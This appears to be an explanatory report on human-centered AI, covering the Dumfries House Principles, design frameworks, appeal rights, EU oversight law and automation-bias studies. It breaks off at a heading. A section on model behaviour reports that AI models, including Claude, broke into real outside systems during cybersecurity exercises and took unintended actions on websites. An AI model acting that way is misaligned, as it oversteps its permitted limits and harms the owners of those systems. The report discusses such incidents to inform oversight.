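# Human-Centered AI: What It Would Require and Whether It Can Be Enforced on Scientists, Companies, Governments and Hackers

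## What does "human-centered AI" mean, and who has promised it?

Human-centered AI is the aim that artificial intelligence should serve people, remain under human control and extend human abilities. Computer scientists use the term for a way of designing software around the people who will work with it, while governments use it for values they want AI to respect. Since 2019, the European Union, Japan, UNESCO, China and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) have put some version of it into official documents, and large AI companies have made similar statements. Hardly anyone opposes the aim, but people disagree about what it would oblige a particular company or ministry to do, and about who could make them do it.

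### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest endorsement, the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, appeared on 4 December 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks among leaders, published the principles and described their origin in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). In September, King Charles III gathered leading figures from the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles. The foundation then ran the confidential discussions that produced the text. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the summit also included people from civil society and government. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, listed among the attendees Jensen Huang, who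 runs the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar; people from Anthropic; and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reported that the King urged them to keep the technology under human control.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of the ten principles. In paraphrase they run:

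1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Caution "at the frontier", where developers build the most capable systems, is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power over AI carry responsibility and should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. All of this holds for machines in the physical world as well as for software.
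7. Developers should make AI safe, honest and transparent from the design stage on.
8. People should share the benefits and the burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

Most of these principles are hard to disagree with, but the drafters list more specific "practical implications" under each one. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that under the accountability principle, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. The drafters also say that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. They warn that data centers may be politically as well as environmentally unsustainable if companies build them without involving the people who live nearby. Faisal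 adds that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human, and that employers should protect the entry-level jobs where young people start out.

Giving people a right of appeal is different from having a human make the decision. If a hospital lets software refuse a treatment and then offers the patient a hearing with a doctor, the patient has an appeal, but software made the original decision.

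The press blurred a similar distinction, between human accountability and human control. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". The heading that Thesis9 lists is narrower than a promise of permanent human control. It concerns accountability, which a person can bear for a machine that nobody was controlling at the time, and it applies only where the stakes are ultimate.

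Reports also differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relied on the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, as did Thesis9 in its own account. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, instead lists "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. The Reuters story in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies, and Faisal wrote that the five-page document has no list of signatories. Faisal's account appeared on a small technology site, but it fits the foundation's, and the foundation would have had every reason to advertise signatures. The companies therefore most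 likely contributed but did not sign. Some of their executives praised the principles. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI", but this does not commit OpenAI to anything in them.

The principles do not appear to be legally binding, although LaCasse called this unclear. The Ditchley Foundation wrote that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". They offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Hassabis told the Buckingham Palace reception that he valued an initiative that "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, The Straits Times reported.

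### A design tradition and a policy phrase

The idea is older than the current AI industry. In the 1980s Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, argued for "human-centred" machinery that would use skilled workers' judgment instead of making it redundant. Meanwhile, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, were learning to start from the user's task. An international standard, ISO 9241-210, now sets out the method. Designers study the setting where people will use the system, specify users' needs, produce a design, evaluate it against those needs, and repeat the process until the design meets them.

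Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and one of the founders of that field, applied the approach to AI in a 2020 paper and a 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*. By his definition, human-centered AI amplifies and augments what people can do, and is reliable, safe and trustworthy. He argued that a system can be highly automated and still give its user a great deal of control. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019 under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy. A year earlier, Li had argued in *The New York Times* that AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, enhance people instead of replacing them, and develop with constant attention to its effects on them. Shneiderman is warier of the first goal, because he thinks that trying to imitate people leads engineers away from building good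 tools.

Governments took up the phrase in 2019. In March, a council under Japan's Cabinet Office issued the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, under which AI must not infringe fundamental rights and should expand people's abilities and their freedom to pursue their own ideas of happiness. In April, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which described human-centric AI as systems used in the service of humanity and the common good to improve human welfare and freedom. The OECD's members adopted their AI principles in May. Under one, titled "Human-centred values and fairness", those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should keep safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that is based on human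 rights and dignity, and under which people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI. China's government called for a "people-centered approach" that increases the wellbeing of humanity in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

Designers and governments both treat AI as a means to human ends, and both say that it should add to what people can do and that some person should be able to decide or intervene. They differ over who the human is. For a designer it is the user, such as a radiologist or a pilot, whom the designer can watch at work and whose errors the designer can count. In the policy documents it is the citizen, or humanity as a whole, and a group that large can't be studied in the same way. Much of the vagueness of the policy language comes from this change of scale. A design team can find out that its product has failed its users, but it is much less clear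 what would show that a country's AI had failed to be human-centric.

### Whose interests count?

If "human" means everybody, human-centered AI has to serve people whose interests conflict. Software that screens job applications can serve the recruiter well and the applicant badly. A chatbot that saves a customer an hour may eliminate a call-center worker's job, and the data center that runs it uses a community's water and power. Calling such a system human-centered doesn't settle which of these people it should favor.

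Researchers often report that a language model answers "like a human". *Which Humans?*, a paper by Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues that first circulated in 2023, tested which humans a model resembles. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, and compared its answers with those of each country's people. The resemblance was strongest for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and it fell steeply with a country's cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of about −0.7. Models have changed a great deal since then, and the paper measured whose outlook a model resembles, which is not quite the same as whose interests it serves. Still, it shows that a developer who tries to build for "humans" in general, without taking further care, may well end up building around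 some humans in particular.

The official documents give different answers to the question, mostly implicitly. The European guidelines start from individual rights, which a person can assert against the state. China's initiative speaks of humanity and the people collectively, which lets a government that claims to represent the people decide what centering AI on them involves. The Dumfries House Principles at least mention particular groups, namely children, young job-seekers, the disadvantaged and people who live near data centers, but do not rank their claims against those of customers or shareholders. The Principles also depart somewhat from a strictly human-centered position by saying that AI must serve the environment as well as human beings, in line with the King's view, quoted by ABC News, that people "are a part of nature, not apart from it".

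The aim still has some meaning, since nearly every party to these disputes would accept that a machine should not decide alone whether to kill someone. But an endorsement of human-centered AI is incomplete unless it specifies which people a system should serve and whose claims should give way in a conflict.

### The charge that the phrase is marketing

A harsher criticism is that companies like the phrase because it requires nothing of them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group, called its process "ethics washing" in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and a colleague had worked on a list of red lines, uses of AI that Europe should prohibit, such as lethal autonomous weapons. By his account, industry representatives and others in the group pressed for softer language, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead of red lines. Metzinger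 was a disappointed participant giving one side of the story, but the change he described was to the wording of the guidelines themselves.

The Dumfries House drafting is open to the same suspicion, because companies took part in confidential talks about the standards the public would judge them by. According to LaCasse, the King said at the palace that the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders cannot tell what anyone proposed and then dropped. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles. He also told the BBC, Thesis9 reports, that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

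The best reply to the charge, from Thesis9, is that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote a public promise against whoever made it. If a company that welcomed the principles later removes every way to appeal to a human, critics can compare what it said with what it did.

This reply holds better for some of the ten principles than for others. No company could breach the statement that AI is an essential engine of human progress, because it describes AI rather than committing anyone to act. "Prudence at the frontier" is nearly as hard to breach, since a company that decides to go faster can call its own pace prudent. The principle of human appeal is easier to test, because a patient or a defendant can ask for an appeal and find out whether it exists. The reply also works only if somebody made the promise. Without signatures, a company whose staff joined a discussion can truthfully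 answer that it never agreed to follow the result.

### Principles, commitments, laws and treaties

The same words about serving humanity can appear in four kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone ignores them.

| Form | What it is | Who owes something under it | What a breach brings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | A general statement of what is right or desirable | Nobody in particular | Criticism |
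| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company or government, with no legal penalty behind it | Whoever made the promise | Criticism and lost trust |
| Law | A rule that a legislature or other competent authority enacts | Everyone whom the law covers | Fines, court orders or prison, if the authorities detect the breach and act on it |
| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | The states that consented, and companies usually only through national laws | Protest, retaliation, or a ruling where the states have accepted a court |

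The Dumfries House text belongs in the top row. In legal terms, the OECD and UNESCO recommendations do too, although governments adopted them formally and report on their progress. A voluntary commitment needs a named party and something for that party to do, as in the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, which includes deadlines. The European Union put the phrase into law with its AI Act of 2024, whose stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. However, the Act's fines are for breaching the detailed duties in its later articles, not for failing to be human-centric.

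The British government's current plans could produce a treaty on AI or another set of principles. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants a global agreement for leaders to ratify at its summit in Manchester, ABC News reported. States ratify treaties, but G20 summits normally end in non-binding declarations.

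Four groups would have to comply for human-centered AI to become more than an aim. Scientists, who work in universities and increasingly in companies, invent the methods and decide what to study and publish. Large technology companies train the most capable models and own much of the hardware that runs them. Governments write the rules for everyone else and also use AI in policing, welfare offices and war. This report uses "hackers" to mean everyone who uses AI unlawfully, from a lone fraudster to a state-backed group that breaks into another country's power grid, although many programmers use the word for any ingenious tinkerer. These groups overlap. A researcher at OpenAI is both a scientist and a company employee, and a state-backed hacker may work for a government that has publicly endorsed human-centered AI.

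## What would an AI system and its maker have to do?

Before human-centered AI can be enforced on a company, someone has to define compliance in enough detail that an outsider could visit the company and check. "A patient can have a doctor reconsider a refusal within 72 hours" is specific enough to check, unlike "AI must serve people." Shneiderman has done more than most to turn vague principles into specific requirements, and he started by defining "human control."

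### Control and automation as separate axes

Engineers long pictured automation as a single line. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale that runs from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. The car industry's levels of self-driving, from 0 to 5, have the same shape. On a scale like this, every gain in automation costs some human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the two can vary separately, and drew them as two axes. His own examples fill the four corners:

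| | Low automation | High automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High human control | A piano: the player makes every note and wants to | A phone camera: software sets the exposure and steadies the image, while the user frames the picture and can tap to move the focus |
| Low human control | A mousetrap: it does one thing, unattended | An airbag: it inflates faster than any driver could react |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complicated tasks in changing conditions, but not for everything. An airbag has to deploy without waiting for permission, and few pianists want help playing the notes. His example of a task that needs both is a pump that gives painkillers to patients after surgery. The simplest pump drips out a fixed dose. A more automated one chooses doses from sensor readings, although no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels. Another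 design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, then locks for six to ten minutes. His preferred pump keeps the trigger and the protection against overdosing, uses machine learning to choose the dose, explains to the patient why it limits the drug, and reports to a control center where hospital staff watch hundreds of pumps. A hospital could check some of this on a workbench by squeezing the trigger twice in five minutes to see whether the pump releases a second dose.

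He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. A car that lets a drunk driver start the engine gives the driver too much control, which is why some cars have a breathalyzer lock. So more human control does not always make a machine more human-centered.

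The framework's weakness is that its axes have no units. Shneiderman listed objective measures of control and autonomy as work for future researchers. Suppose an AI agent writes software alone for six hours and then hands over the result. The user chose the task and can reject the code, which suggests high control, but could not have followed the steps, which suggests low control. Practitioners also disagree about human control. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) asked 120 of them to rate 26 attributes from 1 to 7. Human control came thirteenth, with an average of 5.38, and only one attribute divided respondents more. The ranking shouldn't carry much weight, since all 26 averages fell between 4.8 and 5.9.

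Researchers also disagree about whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Shneiderman insists that it should be a tool. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts AI as a possible collaborator as long as humans keep the leading role and the final authority. In practice, both positions require designers to include a point at which a person can say no and stop the machine.

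Shneiderman's interface rules are easier to check than his axes. He wants a continuous display of whatever matters to the user, quick and reversible actions, progress indicators, and a report on completion. A tester can check reversibility by trying to undo the last thing an agent did. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone, so the agent would have to ask before taking them.

### Fifteen recommendations, and how to tell whether anyone follows them

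Because a careless company can still make a well-designed product, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists 15 recommendations for teams, organizations and whole industries. Most of them name a practice without saying what would prove that a company follows it. The right-hand column below lists evidence that an outsider could ask to see for each recommendation.

| Level | Recommendation | Evidence that someone has met it |
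| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Logs from which an investigator can replay a failure step by step, as with an aircraft's flight recorder |
| Team | 2. Software engineering workflows | Dated records of where the data came from and who approved each change |
| Team | 3. Verification and validation testing | Results from before release, against pass marks that the team fixed in advance |
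| Team | 4. Bias testing | Error rates for each affected group, on data from the place of use |
| Team | 5. Explainable user interfaces | A trial in which ordinary users can say why a decision went against them and what they could do next |
| Organization | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | A launch that managers delayed or cancelled for safety, and the safety staff's budget |
| Organization | 7. Hiring and training for safety | Job descriptions, and staff scores on a practical exercise |
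| Organization | 8. Reporting of failures and near misses | A register showing what managers did about each report |
| Organization | 9. Internal review boards | Minutes of a meeting at which the board changed or rejected a plan |
| Organization | 10. Alignment with industry standards | A certificate from an outside body that names the product and version |
| Industry | 11. Government regulation | Inspection reports, and penalties that companies have paid |
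| Industry | 12. External audits by accounting firms | A published report by auditors who chose their own samples |
| Industry | 13. Insurance against AI failures | A policy, its list of exclusions, and a record of claims paid |
| Industry | 14. Civil society organizations | Tests by outside groups, and the repairs that followed |
| Industry | 15. Professional bodies and research institutes | Standards that disclose who wrote them and who paid |

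Some of this evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. Any chief executive can declare a commitment to safety, but cancelling a launch costs the company money. An empty register of near misses should worry an inspector, because it probably means that staff don't report problems. No company can meet the last five recommendations by itself, because they depend on regulators, auditors and insurers who may not exist yet.

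According to an article on this work in the magazine Research Features, no industry is likely to manage all 15, and researchers still need to test whether each one helps. Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. Without those tests, nobody can say which ones a small company should start with, and a company that chooses for itself will probably choose the cheapest.

### The right of appeal, written as a specification

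The Dumfries House drafters want people to have an appeal to a human when AI plays a part in a grave decision. Take a health insurer whose software reads doctors' requests for treatment and recommends approving or refusing them. For that insurer, the promise might become:

1. The right covers every refusal, reduction or delay of a treatment that a patient's doctor requested, if software produced a score, summary or recommendation that fed into the decision.
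2. The refusal letter tells the patient that software took part, gives the reason in plain words and explains how to appeal. The patient, a relative or the doctor can do so within 60 days.
3. A doctor in the relevant specialty, who had no part in the refusal, hears the appeal. The insurer does not pay or rate reviewers according to how many refusals they uphold.
4. The reviewer answers within 72 hours if the patient's doctor certifies that waiting could do serious harm, and otherwise within 30 days. If the insurer misses the deadline, it pays for the treatment.
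5. The reviewer can reverse the refusal without anyone's consent, and no manager can overrule a reversal.
6. The insurer logs the software version, the data that went in, the recommendation, the reviewer's name and reasons, the minutes spent on the file and the outcome. It keeps the log for six years.
7. An inspector whom the health regulator appoints, and whom the insurer cannot dismiss, examines a random sample of the log every quarter and publishes the results.

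These deadlines are realistic. In the United States, private health plans mainly for older people, called Medicare Advantage plans, must already decide urgent appeals within 72 hours and ordinary appeals about treatment within 30 days.

Two reasonable drafters, one from a patients' group and one from the insurer, would still disagree about nearly every clause, starting with "plays a part". The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention only where a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an insurer could try to avoid this requirement by having a clerk click "confirm". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The patients' drafter would want the right to cover any use of software. The insurer's drafter would answer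 that a search engine also plays a part, and that a right this broad would cover every letter the company sends.

They would also disagree about whether patients should have to ask for a doctor's review. Suppose the insurer receives a million requests a year and refuses 8% of them, a tenth of the refused patients appeal, and each appeal takes 45 minutes. The 8,000 appeals would take 6,000 hours, which is enough work for four doctors who each review files for 1,500 hours a year. If doctors reviewed all 80,000 refusals without being asked, the insurer would need forty. The insurer's drafter would point out that patients pay for those doctors through their premiums. The patients' drafter would reply that the people least likely to appeal are often the sickest. Both are right, and a sensible compromise might make review automatic only for urgent cases.

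Clause 3 lets the insurer employ the reviewer. An outside reviewer would be more independent but slower and more expensive. Under clause 5, the insurer might want a second signature for very expensive treatments, but the patients' drafter would see this as a way to take the power back. Logging the minutes spent on each file would help an inspector spot rubber-stamping, but reviewers could reasonably object to being timed.

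The inspector can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether appeals work. If reviewers reverse only 2% of refusals, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it recommends, as people who check machines often do. To find out, the inspector could plant among their cases 50 refusals that a panel of specialists has already judged wrong. Reversing 45 of them would show that patients have a real chance of overturning a wrong refusal, while reversing only ten would show that they have little chance.

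Other fields would need different clauses. A security agency, for example, would probably object to clause 2, because telling a traveler that software flagged him could tip off the people the agency is looking for.

### Why teams don't apply the principles

Many companies already have written principles, checklists and testing tools, usually for "responsible AI", which largely overlaps with human-centered AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that employers gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also found that staff lacked the training for it, and over 100 described the available tools and guidelines as too abstract for the tasks staff faced. Some engineers tried to remove sex bias from a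 model by deleting the "sex" column from its data, which does little if job history or shopping habits still reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then selectively cited the results to defend the model.

Teams have made progress since the early studies, when they mostly looked for bias after a public embarrassment. Since 2023 many have had regular procedures, and some employers count good documentation towards performance targets. However, the evidence for both the failures and the progress is mostly what people told interviewers, and only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments.

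For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organization, where a governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if her employer made her. One team completed them after the work was over, purely to show clients that it had complied. An auditor who only checked that the forms existed would have passed that team, so auditors should also ask for the edit history.

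The researchers then tried a remedy on 29 practitioners. They used AI to write vivid stories of how a practitioner's own product might hurt someone, such as maintenance software that neglects a rarely used elevator until it traps the one disabled employee who depends on it. Practitioners who read these stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones. The experiment did not test whether they went on to build better products.

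Timing may matter as much as motivation, because it is much easier to drop an idea than a product with a client and a deadline. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who compared several ideas for AI products before their companies had put money into any of them. Ethical risks often dominated their discussions, and they rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds.

*Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby and Xu, 2025) describes five levels that companies can use to grade themselves. At the first, "initial", a few people make isolated efforts. The next three are "developing", "defined" and "managed". At the fifth, "optimizing", human-centered practice is part of the business strategy and users help to design the products. Winby and Xu expect five obstacles: a culture focused on efficiency, competition for money and staff, regulations that differ from place to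 place, older systems that are hard to adapt, and the difficulty of measuring human outcomes.

The model has the last of these problems itself. Many of its measures count activity, such as the share of staff who have had training or the number of ethics checks, and a company could score well on both while its product harmed people. Its two case studies, a scheduling system at the Mayo Clinic and a staff-retention system at IBM, are both rated level 2, so the top three levels have no worked example. Winby and Xu present the cases as organizations using the model, but the accounts they cite date from 2022 and 2023, before they introduced it. The cases are better read as Winby and Xu's own ratings of other people's projects.

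Companies do seem to respond to law. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often get money and staff for this work by pointing to regulations, including ones that had not yet taken effect. This is consistent with the developer's willingness to fill in the template once somebody required it.

### Can a willing maker guarantee how a model behaves?

Everything so far assumes that a company that wants to comply can. This is mostly true for ordinary software, because a programmer can write a rule that blocks the second dose. A large language model's behavior comes from training rather than from rules written line by line. Developers first train the model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that graders score highly. The graders, both people and models, use a written specification to judge what counts as good. This training makes the desired behavior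 more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The best-known specification is OpenAI's Model Spec. The previous edition, *Model Spec* (2025), set out three goals, one of which was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The edition of 29 October 2026 has a more human-centered structure. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It built the new edition around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and showing care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a principle that models cooperate when humans monitor, correct or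 stop them, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

The Spec also partly settles which humans come first. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. That worry is reasonable, but under this arrangement a job applicant whose résumé a recruiter feeds to the model gives no instructions and must rely on the values of care and harm minimization.

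A specification helps most when it settles hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the spec is solid overall but complains that many of its new examples have "overdetermined" answers. An example of refusing a request that is illegal, cruel and dangerous teaches a model very little about handling a request that is only slightly dangerous.

OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition of its Model Spec and that it is exploring other training methods, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters. Under an earlier edition, OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts that test how well models follow each principle. Outsiders can run similar tests, but they would need the company's records to check its commitments about how it trains its models.

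Testing can't provide a guarantee either. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day for a service that answers a billion requests a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

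In 2026, several AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving its Claude models between July and September. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the setup and left it connected to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

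In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted its models' behavior as well as the misconfiguration. It judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company had tried to train into the models. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The company was assessing its own products, though the main finding was against its interest.

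So a maker that wanted safe behavior, and had written down what it wanted, still didn't get it. It can more confidently promise to cut test machines off from the internet, have a second engineer confirm this before each run, keep logs, and notify the owners of any system a model breaks into. In October, after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An auditor could check that by trying to open a web page on one of the test machines.

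## Does putting a human in charge work?

Because makers can't guarantee how a model will behave, lawmakers usually require a person to oversee it. An official, a doctor or a bank clerk is supposed to check what the machine recommends and stop it when it is wrong. Legislators write this requirement into law more often than any other demand of human-centered AI. Most tests of whether people can do the job have had discouraging results, though less so for experts doing their own work than for volunteers solving puzzles.

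### What European law requires

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it, and deliver it in such a way that the overseer can:

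1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border agencies where they consider this requirement disproportionate, although a false match by the police can lead to wrongful detention.

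Article 14 places no duty on the overseer personally and never requires them to override the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

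Much of the wording is open to interpretation. A provider might try to meet the automation bias duty with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this shouldn't be enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also note that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the employer controls many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. They think the employer should share the duty, but a court would have to infer that from the text.

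Proving a breach would be hard too. One bad decision rarely shows that the overseer was deferring to the machine, and sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably call the result unfair or let it pass.

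Technical standards might settle some of this, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies asked for evidence of oversight often point to an organizational chart, according to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but a chart doesn't show whether the overseer has ever stopped anything.

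### Ben Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word. Green concluded that nearly all the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, so better drafting of the policies would not satisfy him.

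He reasons that agencies usually buy such software because it predicts better than their staff, at least in some respects, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. So people accept bad advice, and when they overrule the software, they often reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as was warranted. American judges may ignore risk scores and often do, typically to detain defendants the software recommended releasing.

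Green also objects that human oversight shifts blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation", and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the software companies had put it into use, but the requirement for a human check let them blame lower-ranking officers.

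The argument about ability is less secure than the argument about blame, which holds even if overseers are fairly good at their work. Green himself cites a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A judge who detains someone against the software's advice may know something that the score leaves out, so not every such override is a mistake. Much of Green's evidence also predates chatbots, which people consult differently.

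### What happens when the machine is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so they should have been unusually hard to fool. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half were given the model's real advice and scored 84.9% on average. The others were given advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

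That gap does not prove that the bad advice misled anyone, because the doctors who got it also missed out on good advice and might have scored lower even if they had ignored every error. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group with no AI, which Shaw and Nave included in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer either correctly or wrongly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even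 when it had misled them.

Overseers can also disagree with a machine often and still fail to correct it. Researchers at the European Commission asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, some of it from a system that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Rejecting nearly half of the advice looks like vigorous oversight in a log, but they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than the rest. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that a fairer AI did reduce gender bias, so choosing a better system helped more with that problem than having a person oversee a bad one.

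These results may not carry over to people at work, since volunteers solving puzzles have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found only weak evidence of automation bias in three studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and none in four others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that West Point cadets, some of whom may one day oversee AI that selects targets, followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. A hospital trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, detected no difference between notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and notes by doctors who didn't.

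But expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell to 19.8% when it was wrong. The researchers gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust quickly, but one that errs once in a hundred cases might keep it for years.

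### A reviewer with 200 cases a day

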